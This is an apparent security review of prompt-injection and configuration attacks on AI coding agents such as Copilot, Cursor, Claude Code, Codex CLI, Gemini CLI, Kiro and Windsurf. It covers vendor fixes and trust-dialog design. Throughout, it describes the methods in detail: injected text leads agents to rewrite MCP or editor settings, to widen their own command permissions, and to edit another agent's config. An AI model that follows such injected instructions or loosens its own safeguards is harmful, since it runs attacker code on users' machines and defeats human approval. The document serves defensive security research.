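GitHub's own testing may explain why Microsoft knew about the problem. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a security assessment of Copilot's agent mode. The tester used an issue that mentions 27 and 28 May 2025, a month before Rehberger's report. When asked about the issue, Copilot fetched it through GitHub's MCP server. Following the issue's text, the agent rewrote that server's settings entry so that starting the server would open the calculator. VS Code reloaded the settings immediately, and the calculator appeared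 before the tester could review the change.

Abu's attack on Cursor added a new server, whereas this one replaced the command behind an existing server, so the list of server names did not change.

VS Code's review buttons had the same weakness as Cursor's suggestions. The editor asked the user to "keep" or "undo" each edit, but the file on disk had already changed, so "keep" did nothing. GitHub says this was deliberate because the agent changes several files step by step. This matters little for source code because a bad edit does no harm until someone runs the program, but the host rereads settings after each change. GitHub's tester still considered this attack easier to notice than the data leaks found in the same assessment, because the edit is visible on screen.

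VS Code already required confirmation for every call to an MCP server's tools, but not for edits by the built-in file editor. The agent therefore needed the user's approval to read an issue through an MCP server, but could rewrite the command that starts a server without asking.

The tester misled agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models often did not follow the injected instructions until the tester rephrased them. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the tester could still trick it reliably. GitHub gives no success rates, but it notes that VS Code runs its models at a temperature of zero, which makes their answers more consistent, so an attack that works once is likely to work again.

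Microsoft's record for the Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, is as hard to match with the research as Cursor's was. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12, which is a different program from VS Code, the one Rehberger and GitHub's tester used. The flaw's score is 7.8, partly because Microsoft rated the attack as local and requiring user action. Cursor's flaw has a score of 8.6 and the opposite ratings on both points. Yet in both attacks an outsider writes a text and the user asks an agent to read it, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which flaw was worse.

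Later changes to VS Code went beyond this one setting. GitHub wrote in August that the agent could no longer edit files outside the project. Version 1.104, released on 11 September, added a confirmation before the agent edits dotfiles, common system folders or files outside the project (Visual Studio Code, *August 2025 (version 1.104)*, 2025). The developers also renamed the setting that approves everything, added a warning before it, and switched it off for everyone who had it on. They had noticed that many users were turning it on without much thought, and that some wrongly believed another feature required it. Those users were already in the position that Rehberger's attack created, so an injected agent on their machines would not have needed to change any settings.

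### One agent edits another agent's settings

By September, several vendors had begun blocking their agents from changing their own settings. Rehberger then showed that this protection leaves a gap when a developer uses more than one agent on the same project, as many do to compare results or to have one agent review another's code.

Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* uses GitHub Copilot and Claude Code as its example. Injected text makes Copilot add a malicious server to the file where Claude Code lists its MCP servers. When the developer next opens Claude Code, it loads the new entry and runs its command. Claude Code could then edit Copilot's settings, so that each agent removes the other's restrictions. According to Rehberger, Copilot could also write to Claude Code's permission settings and to the settings of Gemini, Google's coding agent. Both routes from Amp are therefore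 available across products.

The attack works because each host protects only the files that it reads itself. Copilot treats another product's settings file as an ordinary project file. Claude Code treats that file as a record of the user's choices and cannot detect that another agent wrote the entry, since the operating system attributes both agents' edits to the same user. The attacker can therefore start a program even though each host follows its own rules. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, remarked that locking an agent out of its own settings solves the problem only until a second agent works in the same place.

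Rehberger recommends that agents need approval to write to any dotfile or dot folder. This rule is broader than having every host protect the settings files of every other host, which would require a long list that went out of date with each new product. He also suggests that each product keep its settings where other agents can't easily reach them. A host could also ask the user before it acts on a server entry that has changed since the last approval. It wouldn't need to know who made the change.

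The rule for dotfiles misses some files that steer agents, because their names don't start with a dot. `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` contain standing instructions that agents read at the start of a task. An injected agent that writes to them can influence the next agent without changing its tools. VS Code began to load `AGENTS.md` automatically in version 1.104, the same release that introduced the confirmation for dotfiles, but the file isn't in any category that the release notes list as protected by default.

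It is unclear how far Rehberger's example still applied to VS Code when he published it. Willison linked to the post on 24 September, thirteen days after version 1.104 came out. That release should have made Copilot ask before writing at least some of the files Rehberger mentions, but he does not say which version he used. The release also turned off, by default, a feature that let VS Code itself pick up MCP servers from the lists of other applications, such as Claude Code.

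Microsoft did not consider the cross-agent demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix, though it told Rehberger that it might improve its mitigations. The attack does require more conditions than the earlier ones, because the victim has to use two agents on the same files and the second has to run before anyone notices the change. But the decision also reflects a problem of responsibility, since the flaw comes from how two companies' products interact and neither company could fully fix it alone.

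Willison resolved to run such agents in a locked-down container, separated from the rest of the machine. This would limit the damage from a malicious command run inside the container. The container would not help if the developer shared the project folder with a second agent outside it, because the altered settings file would be in that folder.

### IDEsaster: thirty flaws in AI coding tools

In December 2025, Marzouk published the results of six months of testing AI code editors under the name IDEsaster, from IDE (integrated development environment). The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVE numbers. They affected Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline and Kiro, among others. Marzouk said that every AI editor tested was open to several of the same attack chains.

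The Hacker News describes three types of attack and lists the products each type affects. Counting each product once per type gives fourteen cases, eight of which involve settings files.

| What the injected agent writes | What the editor then does | Cases | With a CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data file that refers to a web address under the attacker's control | Contacts the address and thereby leaks data | 6 | 3 |
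| The editor's settings | Runs a program from a location the attacker chose | 5 | 4 |
| A workspace file, which stores settings for a group of folders | Applies the settings, which leads to code execution | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten CVE numbers listed in the report belong to the two types of flaw that change settings. These ten are only examples, so they don't show what share of all 30 flaws concerned settings.

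The leak in the first row doesn't require changing any settings. An agent reads a sensitive file, then writes a JSON file that includes the web address of a schema, which describes what the JSON file should contain. The editor automatically fetches the schema to check the file, and the request carries the stolen data to the attacker's server.

The attacks on editor settings use options that existed long before AI agents. For example, an editor may need an outside program to check PHP code, and a setting stores that program's location. An injected agent changes the setting to point to a malicious file, which the editor runs the next time it needs the checker. The agent never asks to use the terminal, adds an MCP server, or changes its own permissions.

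Attackers can use workspace files in a similar way, and users may not know these files exist. The editor creates one automatically for a session with several folders, according to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE's entry covers Cursor up to version 1.6 and lists a compromised MCP server as one way for an attacker to reach the agent. Both kinds of attack on settings require an agent that can write files without approval, which the affected tools allowed by default inside the project folder. The user therefore did not have to click anything or reopen the project.

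Most of IDEsaster is not configuration rewriting in the strict sense, because the settings belong to the editor, not the agent. The Hacker News makes the same distinction, contrasting Marzouk's attacks with earlier ones that changed an agent's configuration. The two kinds are not separated as clearly in the CVE catalogue. CVE-2025-53773 is the number for Rehberger's attack on Copilot's approvals, but the report also lists it for Marzouk's attack on a program's location.

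Marzouk blames the way companies add agents to existing editors. They assume that features which have been safe for years will stay safe, but those features were designed for a person who decides what to write in the settings. Protecting only `mcp.json` would have stopped none of the eight attacks on settings in the form Marzouk found them. Protecting the project file that holds Copilot's approval setting would also have stopped the Copilot attack that changes the setting for a program's location, because both settings are in that file, but not the attack through workspace files. Claude Code's makers responded to the two cases involving their product with a security warning, which leaves the decision to the user.

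## August 2025 to August 2026: settings that arrive with a repository

In the attacks of mid-2025, an outsider's text had to get the agent to edit its own settings. An attacker who can put files in a repository can supply a configuration file directly, without deceiving the model. The developer downloads the file with the rest of the project, and when the host starts, it runs the command in that file. The model may not have read anything by then, so training it to resist injected instructions doesn't help. The only remaining safeguard is the user's decision whether to trust a server or a folder.

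Hosts read settings from a repository so that a team can share one list of MCP servers and new members get the same tools without any set-up. But anyone who can change the repository can also change which programs start on the other members' machines.

### MCPoison: approval tied to a name

On 5 August 2025, four days after Abu's post on CurXecute, researchers at the security company Check Point published a different flaw in Cursor, which they called MCPoison. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) explains that Cursor looked for MCP server entries each time a user opened a project. If it found a new one, it asked the user to approve it and stored the approval under the entry's name. From then on, Cursor checked only the name, not whether the command and arguments were still the ones the user had seen.

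Suppose an attacker with write access to a shared repository adds an entry called `build-helper`, whose command is `echo hello`. A colleague opens the project and approves the harmless command. The attacker then replaces the command but keeps the name. When the colleague next downloads the team's changes or reopens the project, Cursor runs the new command without asking. It does this every time the project opens, so the attacker regains access after each restart. In Check Point's demonstration, the replacement command gave the researchers remote control of the machine.

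The error is the same as in the rug pull of April 2025, which changed a tool's description. The effect is more direct here because a changed command runs without having to influence a model first.

According to the CVE record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker needs either write access to a branch (a parallel version of the project) that the victim uses and that contains an approved server, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. An injected agent with a file editor could give the attacker that second ability. The flaw's severity score is 7.2, partly because the attacker needs this access. In August 2025, the record listed no known exploitation.

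Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention MCPoison, but Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. Cursor may have become stricter since. In *Enable MCP Notifiat*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user of version 2.4.22 writes that Cursor leaves an edited project server switched off without any notice. The user wanted the old prompt back, but leaving the server off is safer against an attacker who relies on people approving changes without checking them.

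### Commands that ran before the user answered

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, could start a repository's MCP server without ever asking the developer. An environment variable, `CODEX_HOME`, tells Codex where to find its configuration, and Codex also loaded variables from a project's `.env` file. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, showed that a repository's `.env` file could point `CODEX_HOME` at a folder in the same repository, where a configuration file listed an MCP server. When a developer ran Codex in that repository, it started the server immediately. OpenAI fixed this on 20 August 2025, thirteen days after the report, by preventing `.env` files from redirecting `CODEX_HOME` into a project.

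Check Point's researchers also found three flaws in Claude Code, which they reported between July and October 2025. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) began with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session, for example to tidy a file after each edit. A repository's settings file could define a hook that ran at the start of a session. Claude Code showed a dialog that asked whether to trust the folder and mentioned executing files "with your permission". The researchers expected Claude Code to ask again before running any command, as it does when the model wants to use the terminal. But their hook, which opened a calculator, ran as soon as they accepted the dialog.

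In August 2025, Anthropic responded with a new dialog that warned users more explicitly that commands in `.mcp.json`, the project's list of MCP servers, might run. The researchers then looked for a way to start a server before the user could respond, and found two settings that approve project servers in advance, one for all servers and the other for those listed by name. The settings save teams from repeating approvals, but a repository could include them in its own settings file and so approve its own servers. The test calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. In September, Anthropic prevented MCP servers from starting until the user had approved.

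Their last finding, reported in October, was a way to steal a developer's API key without running any program on their machine. The key is a secret that identifies the developer's account and lets Anthropic bill it. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the developer had answered the trust dialog. A malicious repository could direct those requests to the attacker's server.

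A stolen key could expose a whole team's files, because every key in an Anthropic workspace can access the files stored there. Anthropic did not let users download uploaded files, but the researchers had Claude copy one with its code tool and then downloaded the copy. An attacker could also delete the team's files or run up its bill. A fix in December 2025 stopped Claude Code from sending any requests before the user confirms the dialog. The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 5.3, compared with 8.7 for each of the other two, neither of which depends on shared access within a team.

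### Unattended runs

Many projects run a coding agent automatically, for example to review each pull request. A GitHub workflow starts a temporary machine called a runner, downloads the proposed code and launches the agent. Nobody is there to answer a trust dialog, yet the runner may hold the keys the project uses to publish its software.

When no user was present to approve a folder, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, trusted whatever folder it started in and loaded configuration and environment variables from the project's `.gemini` folder. If the workflow was reviewing a stranger's pull request, the stranger could have written those files. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory of April 2026, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Novee Security, one of the companies that found the flaw, wrote in a report quoted by The Hacker News that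 the attacker's commands ran before the agent's sandbox had started. The flaw had no CVE number at first, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

Google's update stopped unattended runs from loading these files unless the workflow explicitly marks the folder as trusted, which broke some existing workflows. The person who writes the workflow now decides whether to trust the folder, and has to judge in advance whether strangers can supply the workflow's input. The same update fixed a flaw that did require prompt injection. In a mode that approves every tool call, Gemini CLI had ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so a user who permitted only `echo` had in effect permitted every command.

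Anthropic's GitHub Action, a ready-made workflow step that runs Claude Code on pull requests and issues, had a similar problem. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how the action downloaded the pull request's branch, read its `.mcp.json`, and always switched on the setting that approves every project server. An attacker only had to open a pull request containing a server entry. When a maintainer asked Claude to review it, for instance in a comment, the runner started the attacker's program without asking anyone to approve the server. The program could then read the workflow's secrets. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an automatic trigger could also have started the program.

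Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026. The next day, an automated triage system classified it as a configuration issue, and Tenable objected. Anthropic reopened the report and rated the flaw low severity, then later medium. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the fix replaces the pull request's `.claude` folder and `.mcp.json` with the versions from the base branch, the one the pull request proposes to change. Claude Code can still review the stranger's code, but with settings the maintainers have already accepted.

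The seven flaws differ most in what the host asked, and when.

| Flaw | What the host loaded from the project | When it took effect | What the user was asked | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, MCPoison | A changed server command | On syncing or opening the project | To approve the earlier command | 1.3 |
| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-61260 | A redirected configuration with a server | At start-up | Nothing | 0.23.0 |
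| Claude Code, hooks | A hook command | After the user trusted the folder | To trust the folder, without a clear warning about hooks | 1.0.87 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A server and the setting that approves it | Before the user answered | To trust the folder, too late | 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | A new address for requests to the model | Before the user answered | To trust the folder, too late | 2.0.65 |
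| Gemini CLI, unattended | Configuration and environment variables | At the start of the run | Nothing | 0.39.1 |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action, CVE-2026-47751 | A server entry in a pull request | When a person or an automatic trigger started the action | Nothing about the server | 1.0.74 |

Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version for the last flaw, while Anthropic's advisory and NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* list 1.0.74. Workflows pinned to an older version did not receive the fix automatically.

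### Four trust dialogs

These fixes made the trust dialog more important, because more of the host's behaviour now depended on the user's answer. On 7 May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, a comparison of the dialogs in four command-line agents. *TrustFall* reports that all four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. All four also preselected "yes", so pressing Enter was enough to trust the folder.

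| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, although a name such as "linter" doesn't reveal what command will run.

Claude Code's dialog had become less informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that `.mcp.json` could run code, and it let the user open the project with MCP switched off. The later dialog asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust" and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Donenfeld and Vanunu describe a warning like the older one as Anthropic's response to their report on hooks, so Anthropic seems to have removed part of an earlier security fix.

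The word "here" is also too narrow, because an MCP server started from the project can read the user's SSH keys, cloud passwords and other projects. A user who wants Claude Code to work on the files in one folder could reasonably accept the dialog without expecting that.

The attack on Claude Code still relied on the two settings that let a repository approve its own MCP servers. Anthropic had made them take effect only after the trust dialog, but repositories could still set them. Adversa AI contrasts them with a setting that lets the model use its tools without approval. If a project contains that setting, Claude Code shows a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. The MCP server settings trigger no such warning, even though a server starts without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two kinds of setting work on different surfaces, and that the warning is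 an extra layer of defence on one of them.

Adversa AI also demonstrated the attack in an unattended run of Anthropic's GitHub Action and presented it as a current risk. This is hard to reconcile with the fix Tenable had confirmed in March, unless the test workflow used an older version or loaded the settings another way.

Organisations can override a project's settings with centrally managed ones, which would block this attack on every machine the managed settings cover. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company had rarely seen customers configure managed settings securely (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*).

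### A stranger's branch in a trusted folder

A clearer dialog helps someone opening an unfamiliar project but does little for maintainers, who have good reason to trust a project they wrote themselves. On 6 August 2026, Kevin Breen of the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs described what can happen to them months later.

*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, 2026) describes an attack on a maintainer who has already trusted the project's folder. A stranger submits a pull request that adds a new `.mcp.json`. When the maintainer switches to that branch to review it and opens Claude Code, Claude Code starts the server listed in the file before the maintainer types anything, even if the maintainer isn't signed in. The attack therefore works on maintainers who follow security advice to review a change before accepting it.

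Anthropic told Breen that Claude Code was working as designed. In its view, trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the user later checks out into that folder, including other branches. The trust dialog is therefore not meant to protect against a malicious pull request.

Anthropic had given a similar answer to a researcher writing as Elliot Belt. Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that when a user approved an individual server, Claude Code stored only its name, as Cursor had before the MCPoison fix, so someone could then change the command behind the name. Anthropic closed the report, saying that anyone who can change a project's `.mcp.json`, for instance through a merged pull request, already has significant trust within the project. That reasoning doesn't cover Breen's case, because the maintainer had not merged the pull request, and anyone can open one on a public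 repository.

Belt saw Claude Code prompt for approval before it started a server with a new name, but Breen reports no such prompt. They may have tested different versions. Such a prompt offers little protection, since a branch can also contain the settings that approve its servers in advance.

### Does trust in a folder cover its later contents?

In February 2026, the AI security company Mindgard reported the same behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* sets out their reasons and argues against them.

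The companies consistently treat it as a flaw if a project's command runs before the user trusts the folder, and Anthropic fixed the cases of this that Check Point reported. If the command runs afterwards, they consider the user to have agreed to it. Anthropic expects teams to catch malicious changes through code review, as they would elsewhere in the project. Developers also routinely run a project's tests and build scripts, where a malicious contributor could hide a command instead. OpenAI added that frequent prompts would lead users to approve them without reading, especially if several tools each asked about the same change.

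Mindgard replies that teams rarely change these settings, so there would be few extra prompts. It also doubts that a reviewer would notice one changed word in a configuration file among forty others, or know that the word determines which program starts. The people who can change a project also vary over time, so trust that a user gave in January also applies to a contractor who joins in July, or to someone who steals a colleague's access token in March.

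Both sides cite VS Code as a precedent. Anthropic told Breen that its model is the same as VS Code's workspace trust, which does not ask again when the user downloads new content. That is correct for the folder as a whole. But VS Code also requires the user to confirm trust again when a project MCP server's configuration changes, according to documentation that Mindgard quotes. The researchers want this kind of repeat prompt.

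Anthropic's handling of its own GitHub Action also supports the researchers' argument. The company treated a server entry in a stranger's pull request as a vulnerability, and the Action now discards the entry before Claude Code starts. On a maintainer's computer, Claude Code runs the same entry. Anthropic can reasonably point out that the maintainer had trusted the folder, while nobody had done so on the runner. But the maintainer made that decision before the stranger's branch existed, so it isn't evidence that the branch is safe.

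The dialog's wording supports the researchers on this point. It warns that Claude Code may execute files, so the user has agreed to some risk. But its question about the project is in the present tense, and it doesn't mention later changes, other branches or programs that start by themselves. A maintainer can't use it to trust the project but exclude strangers' pull requests. Anthropic is free to decide what the dialog protects against, but the dialog doesn't obtain the broad consent the company attributes to it. Restoring the old MCP warning would not be enough, since the user would still see it only once. The host would have to ask again when the settings change, as Mindgard and Breen propose, or refuse to load settings from an unreviewed branch.

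OpenAI has accepted this principle for hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (3 August 2026) reports that Codex asks users to review the exact definition of each hook, and asks again if the definition changes. Yet Codex started a project's MCP server as soon as the user trusted the folder. Both settings contain a command from the repository, so the worry about too many prompts doesn't explain why only hooks need a second approval.

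Asking about hooks and servers would still leave other routes open. In Datadog's test of Claude Code, the project's settings file contained no hook or server, but it changed the list of folders in which the computer looks for programs. When Claude Code tried to run the version-control program Git at start-up to learn about the project, it ran a script named `git` from the repository instead. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced in its changelog that Claude Code on Windows now ignores folders given relative to the project when it looks for programs such as Git.

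Git's own settings can cause the same problem. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws in seven command-line agents, which Manifold Security published in September. When Git checks for changed files, it can run a helper command named in the project's `.git` folder. These agents ask Git to do this check at start-up. Cloning a repository doesn't copy that setting, but a zip file or shared folder can contain it. In Claude Code, the command ran before the user accepted the trust dialog, so it crossed the boundary as Anthropic defines it.

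## July 2025 to July 2026: the same flaw returns in Kiro and other tools

A trust dialog covers the settings that come with a project. It doesn't help if the agent writes new settings after the user has trusted the folder, as agents did in Cursor, Amp and Copilot in mid-2025. The makers of those products fixed the reported cases, but researchers later found the same flaw in other tools. They found it in Kiro, an AI code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), in July 2025 and again in February 2026, six months after AWS released a fix.

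### A fix for one of two modes

Rehberger tested Kiro on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it. The agent could write files without the developer's approval. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two ways to exploit this to run a program, both of which Rehberger also found in Amp that month.

One way was to extend the list of terminal commands that Kiro ran without asking, which it kept in the project folder in `.vscode/settings.json`. Rehberger put instructions in a comment in a small program and asked Kiro about the file. Kiro added a wildcard that allowed every command, then opened the calculator from the terminal. Also following the instructions, it turned the editor's colour scheme red. Kiro read both settings from the same file, so an agent that could change the colour scheme could also change its own permissions.

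The other way was to add an MCP server to `.kiro/settings/mcp.json`. The new entry contained a short Python program, and Kiro ran it as soon as the agent saved the file.

Rehberger advised AWS to have Kiro wait for approval before writing files, and to move sensitive options such as the command list from the project folder to the user's profile. AWS released version 0.1.42 on 1 August. According to AWS's October security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), this version required confirmation for both kinds of change, but only in Supervised mode.

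Kiro has two modes. In Autopilot, the default, the agent works through a task and its changes take effect immediately. In Supervised mode, which users have to choose, the agent pauses after each turn so that the user can accept or reject its changes. According to *Privacy and security*, in Kiro's current documentation, the agent has the same abilities in both modes. Even in Supervised mode it writes to disk first, and Kiro restores the old files if the user rejects the changes. As with VS Code's review buttons, review after the write is too late for a settings file, so the fix had to require approval beforehand. AWS added that step only in Supervised mode.

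The bulletin gives no reason for leaving out Autopilot. That mode is meant to spare users from confirmations, so asking before every write would have defeated its purpose. But Kiro could have asked only before changes to the few files that control which programs run, since an agent seldom needs to change those files.

AWS also wrote that the flaw "requires local system access", but an attacker can deliver the instructions without already being on the machine. Rehberger's instructions were in a local file, which a developer can get by downloading a stranger's code. Rehberger also names tool results and uploaded images as ways to deliver the text. AWS did not give the flaw a CVE number, so security teams that track flaws by number had no entry showing that Autopilot was still vulnerable.

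### A hidden paragraph and a warning without effect

Working with a researcher from Kodem Security, the security company Intezer developed a new attack on Kiro and reported it on 11 February 2026. Fishbein (2026) published the details on 20 July in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*.

The attack starts with a web page that looks like ordinary programming documentation. The page contains a paragraph in white letters one pixel high, which a person can't see but the model reads. The developer asks Kiro to fetch the page. Kiro asks for permission to contact an unfamiliar address, and the developer agrees. The agent follows the hidden paragraph and uses Kiro's file-writing tool to add an MCP server called `telemetry` to `mcp.json`. Kiro allowed this without approval, although it already restricted writes to some other files. Kiro then reloaded the configuration and started the server.

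In the demonstration, the server's command sent the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system type to a listener every ten seconds. The researchers ran the listener on their own machine, but the entry could have run any command the developer could run.

Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up asking the user to approve the changed MCP configuration, but reloaded the file whatever the user answered. This was arguably worse than showing no pop-up, because a user who refused had reason to believe that the server had not started.

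The `mcp.json` in this attack was in the user's home folder, where Kiro's agent, like Amp's, could write. Rehberger's advice to keep sensitive options in the user's profile would therefore not have been enough by itself.

Intezer tested Kiro 0.9.2 on macOS and 0.10.16 on Ubuntu. The researchers let Kiro choose the model automatically and, on macOS, also ran the attack with Qwen 3 Coder in Autopilot mode. The model sometimes summarised the page and ignored the hidden paragraph, but the attack succeeded within one or two attempts. Fishbein does not give the number of trials, so the attack success rate is unknown.

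The wording of the test request also helped the attacker. In the published demonstration, the developer told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions". Fishbein presents "summarize this documentation" as a routine request that would be enough, and The Hacker News repeats this, but a model has less reason to act on a page it has only been asked to summarise. The result applies most directly to a developer who asks Kiro to install something by following its documentation, which is also a common request.

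AWS told the researchers on 3 April that the latest release contained the fix, but did not name the version. The researchers tested 0.11.130 and found that the attack no longer worked. In April, Kiro's release notes for 0.11, *MCP Registry Governance, Model Governance, and Document Attachments*, covered company controls over servers and models, and files attached to chats. They did not mention a security fix, so a user who read them would have seen no reason to update quickly. The Hacker News reports that Intezer tested only the editor, so the tests do not show whether Kiro's command-line and web versions had the same flaw.

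### The CVE number that belongs to another attack

AWS decided not to issue a CVE number for Intezer's attack, and The Hacker News found none in the US vulnerability database on 21 July. Some secondary accounts still give it one. For example, *The Kiro MCP Config Rewrite* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Intezer's post as the full disclosure of CVE-2026-10591. That number belongs to a flaw that the security company Cymulate reported on 2 February, nine days before Intezer's report.

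Cymulate's researchers used tasks, a feature that Kiro inherited from VS Code. A task is a command that the editor can run for a project, such as starting a test server, and a setting can make it run whenever someone opens the folder. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes how injected text in a project's introductory file or on a web page makes the agent write such a task into `.vscode/tasks.json`. Kiro runs the command the next time the user opens the project. The user must have trusted the folder, but Kiro asks only once, and the agent can add the task at any time afterwards.

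According to Kalendarov and colleagues, VS Code stops its agent from changing such settings without explicit approval. So Kiro had inherited the automatic tasks without an equivalent check on its own agent.

The two attacks were easily confused because both use the same file-writing tool and AWS fixed both in the 0.11 series. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), the bulletin of 2 June, concerns commands that run when a folder opens, whereas Intezer's command ran within seconds of the write, and AWS credits only Cymulate. The bulletin refers to writes to "execution-sensitive paths" and gives `.vscode/tasks.json` only as an example, so a reader could take the phrase to include `mcp.json`. The full record, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), still had the same description and credit after an update on 20 October.

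| Reported by | File the agent writes | When the command runs | Fix | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, July 2025 | `.vscode/settings.json` | When the agent next uses the terminal | 0.1.42, in Supervised mode only | None |
| Rehberger, July 2025 | `.kiro/settings/mcp.json` | When the agent saves the file | 0.1.42, in Supervised mode only | None |
| Cymulate, February 2026 | `.vscode/tasks.json` | When the user next opens the folder | 0.11 | CVE-2026-10591 |
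| Intezer and Kodem Security, February 2026 | `mcp.json` in the user's home folder | When Kiro reloads the file | Confirmed in 0.11.130 | None at publication |

The CVE record lists versions before 0.11 as affected, but Intezer confirmed a fix for the attack through `mcp.json` only in 0.11.130. An early 0.11 build therefore counts as fixed under the CVE, though Intezer's test doesn't show that it stops this attack. An older copy of the record lists every version below 11 as affected, apparently a slip for 0.11, so a scanner relying on it would have flagged patched versions too.

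Kiro now treats both files as protected paths. According to its documentation, the protected paths also include everything in a project's `.vscode` and `.git` folders and the workspace files that Marzouk used in IDEsaster. Kiro matches `mcp.json` by file name in any location, which covers both Rehberger's attack and Intezer's. In both modes, Kiro asks the user before writing to a protected path. If the user refuses, the agent skips that change and continues with the task.

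### Windsurf: an edit without any question

In April 2026, a flaw in another AI code editor, Windsurf, received a CVE number. The attack follows nearly the same sequence that Intezer had found in Kiro. NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026) describes how Windsurf processes a web document containing an attacker's instructions, changes its local MCP configuration, and registers a malicious server that runs commands. The user doesn't have to do anything after Windsurf reads the document. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.0.

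The security company OX Security found the flaw while studying the way many products start local MCP servers. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that injected text could also change the MCP configuration of Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Only Windsurf received a CVE number, because the other products asked the user at least once before the edit. Their makers don't count an edit the user allowed as a vulnerability, even if the user didn't know what the new entry would do.

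Asking for approval once gives an attentive user a chance to stop the attack, provided the host shows the new command and not only a request to edit `mcp.json`.

The CVE record lists one affected version, 1.9544.26, while OX Security lists all versions as affected, and neither lists a fixed version. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Windsurf still wrote an agent's changes to disk before the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons appeared, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*. Their test used a symbolic link, a file that redirects any write to another file. By the time the user saw the buttons, the agent had already added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. A year earlier, Cursor had also saved edits before approval.

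OX Security says all the flaws in its advisory arise because Anthropic's MCP software runs whatever command a configuration contains. Anthropic regards this as expected behaviour. Windsurf's own design choices better explain its flaw, because it let the agent edit its MCP configuration file and then started the new server without asking the user. A restriction on commands would also have been hard to enforce. Upsonic and Flowise, also in the advisory, allowed only a few familiar programs to start MCP servers, but the researchers got around this by passing their own command to one of those programs as an argument.

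### Anthropic's own Git server

Cyata, a company that makes security software for agents, found a related weakness in an MCP server. Anthropic maintains `mcp-server-git` as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to follow. It lets an agent use Git. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws, each of which an attacker could reach through text that the agent reads:

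- **CVE-2025-68145:** A user could configure the server for one repository, but the server never compared the agent's requests with that setting. The agent could therefore use any repository on the machine.
- **CVE-2025-68143:** The `git_init` tool could turn any folder into a repository. An injected agent could do this to the folder that holds the user's SSH keys and then read the keys into its context through Git.
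- **CVE-2025-68144:** The `git_diff` tool, which compares versions, passed its argument to Git unchecked. Git could read the argument as an option to save the result to a file, and so overwrite any file the server could reach, usually with nothing.

None of these flaws could run an attacker's program unless the agent also had a way to write files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server or the editor's built-in tool. The researchers first considered Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but these need a permission that neither writing tool could set. They then used filters, which are commands in a repository's settings that Git runs on files as it adds them. The agent created a repository in a folder it could write to, added a filter to its settings, and asked the Git server to add a file, which made Git run the filter's command.

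The agent again wrote a command into a file, and ordinary software later ran the command, though as in most of IDEsaster, the altered settings were not the agent's own. A user who checked each server separately could have missed the risk, because the Filesystem server was supposed to write files and the Git server was supposed to add them.

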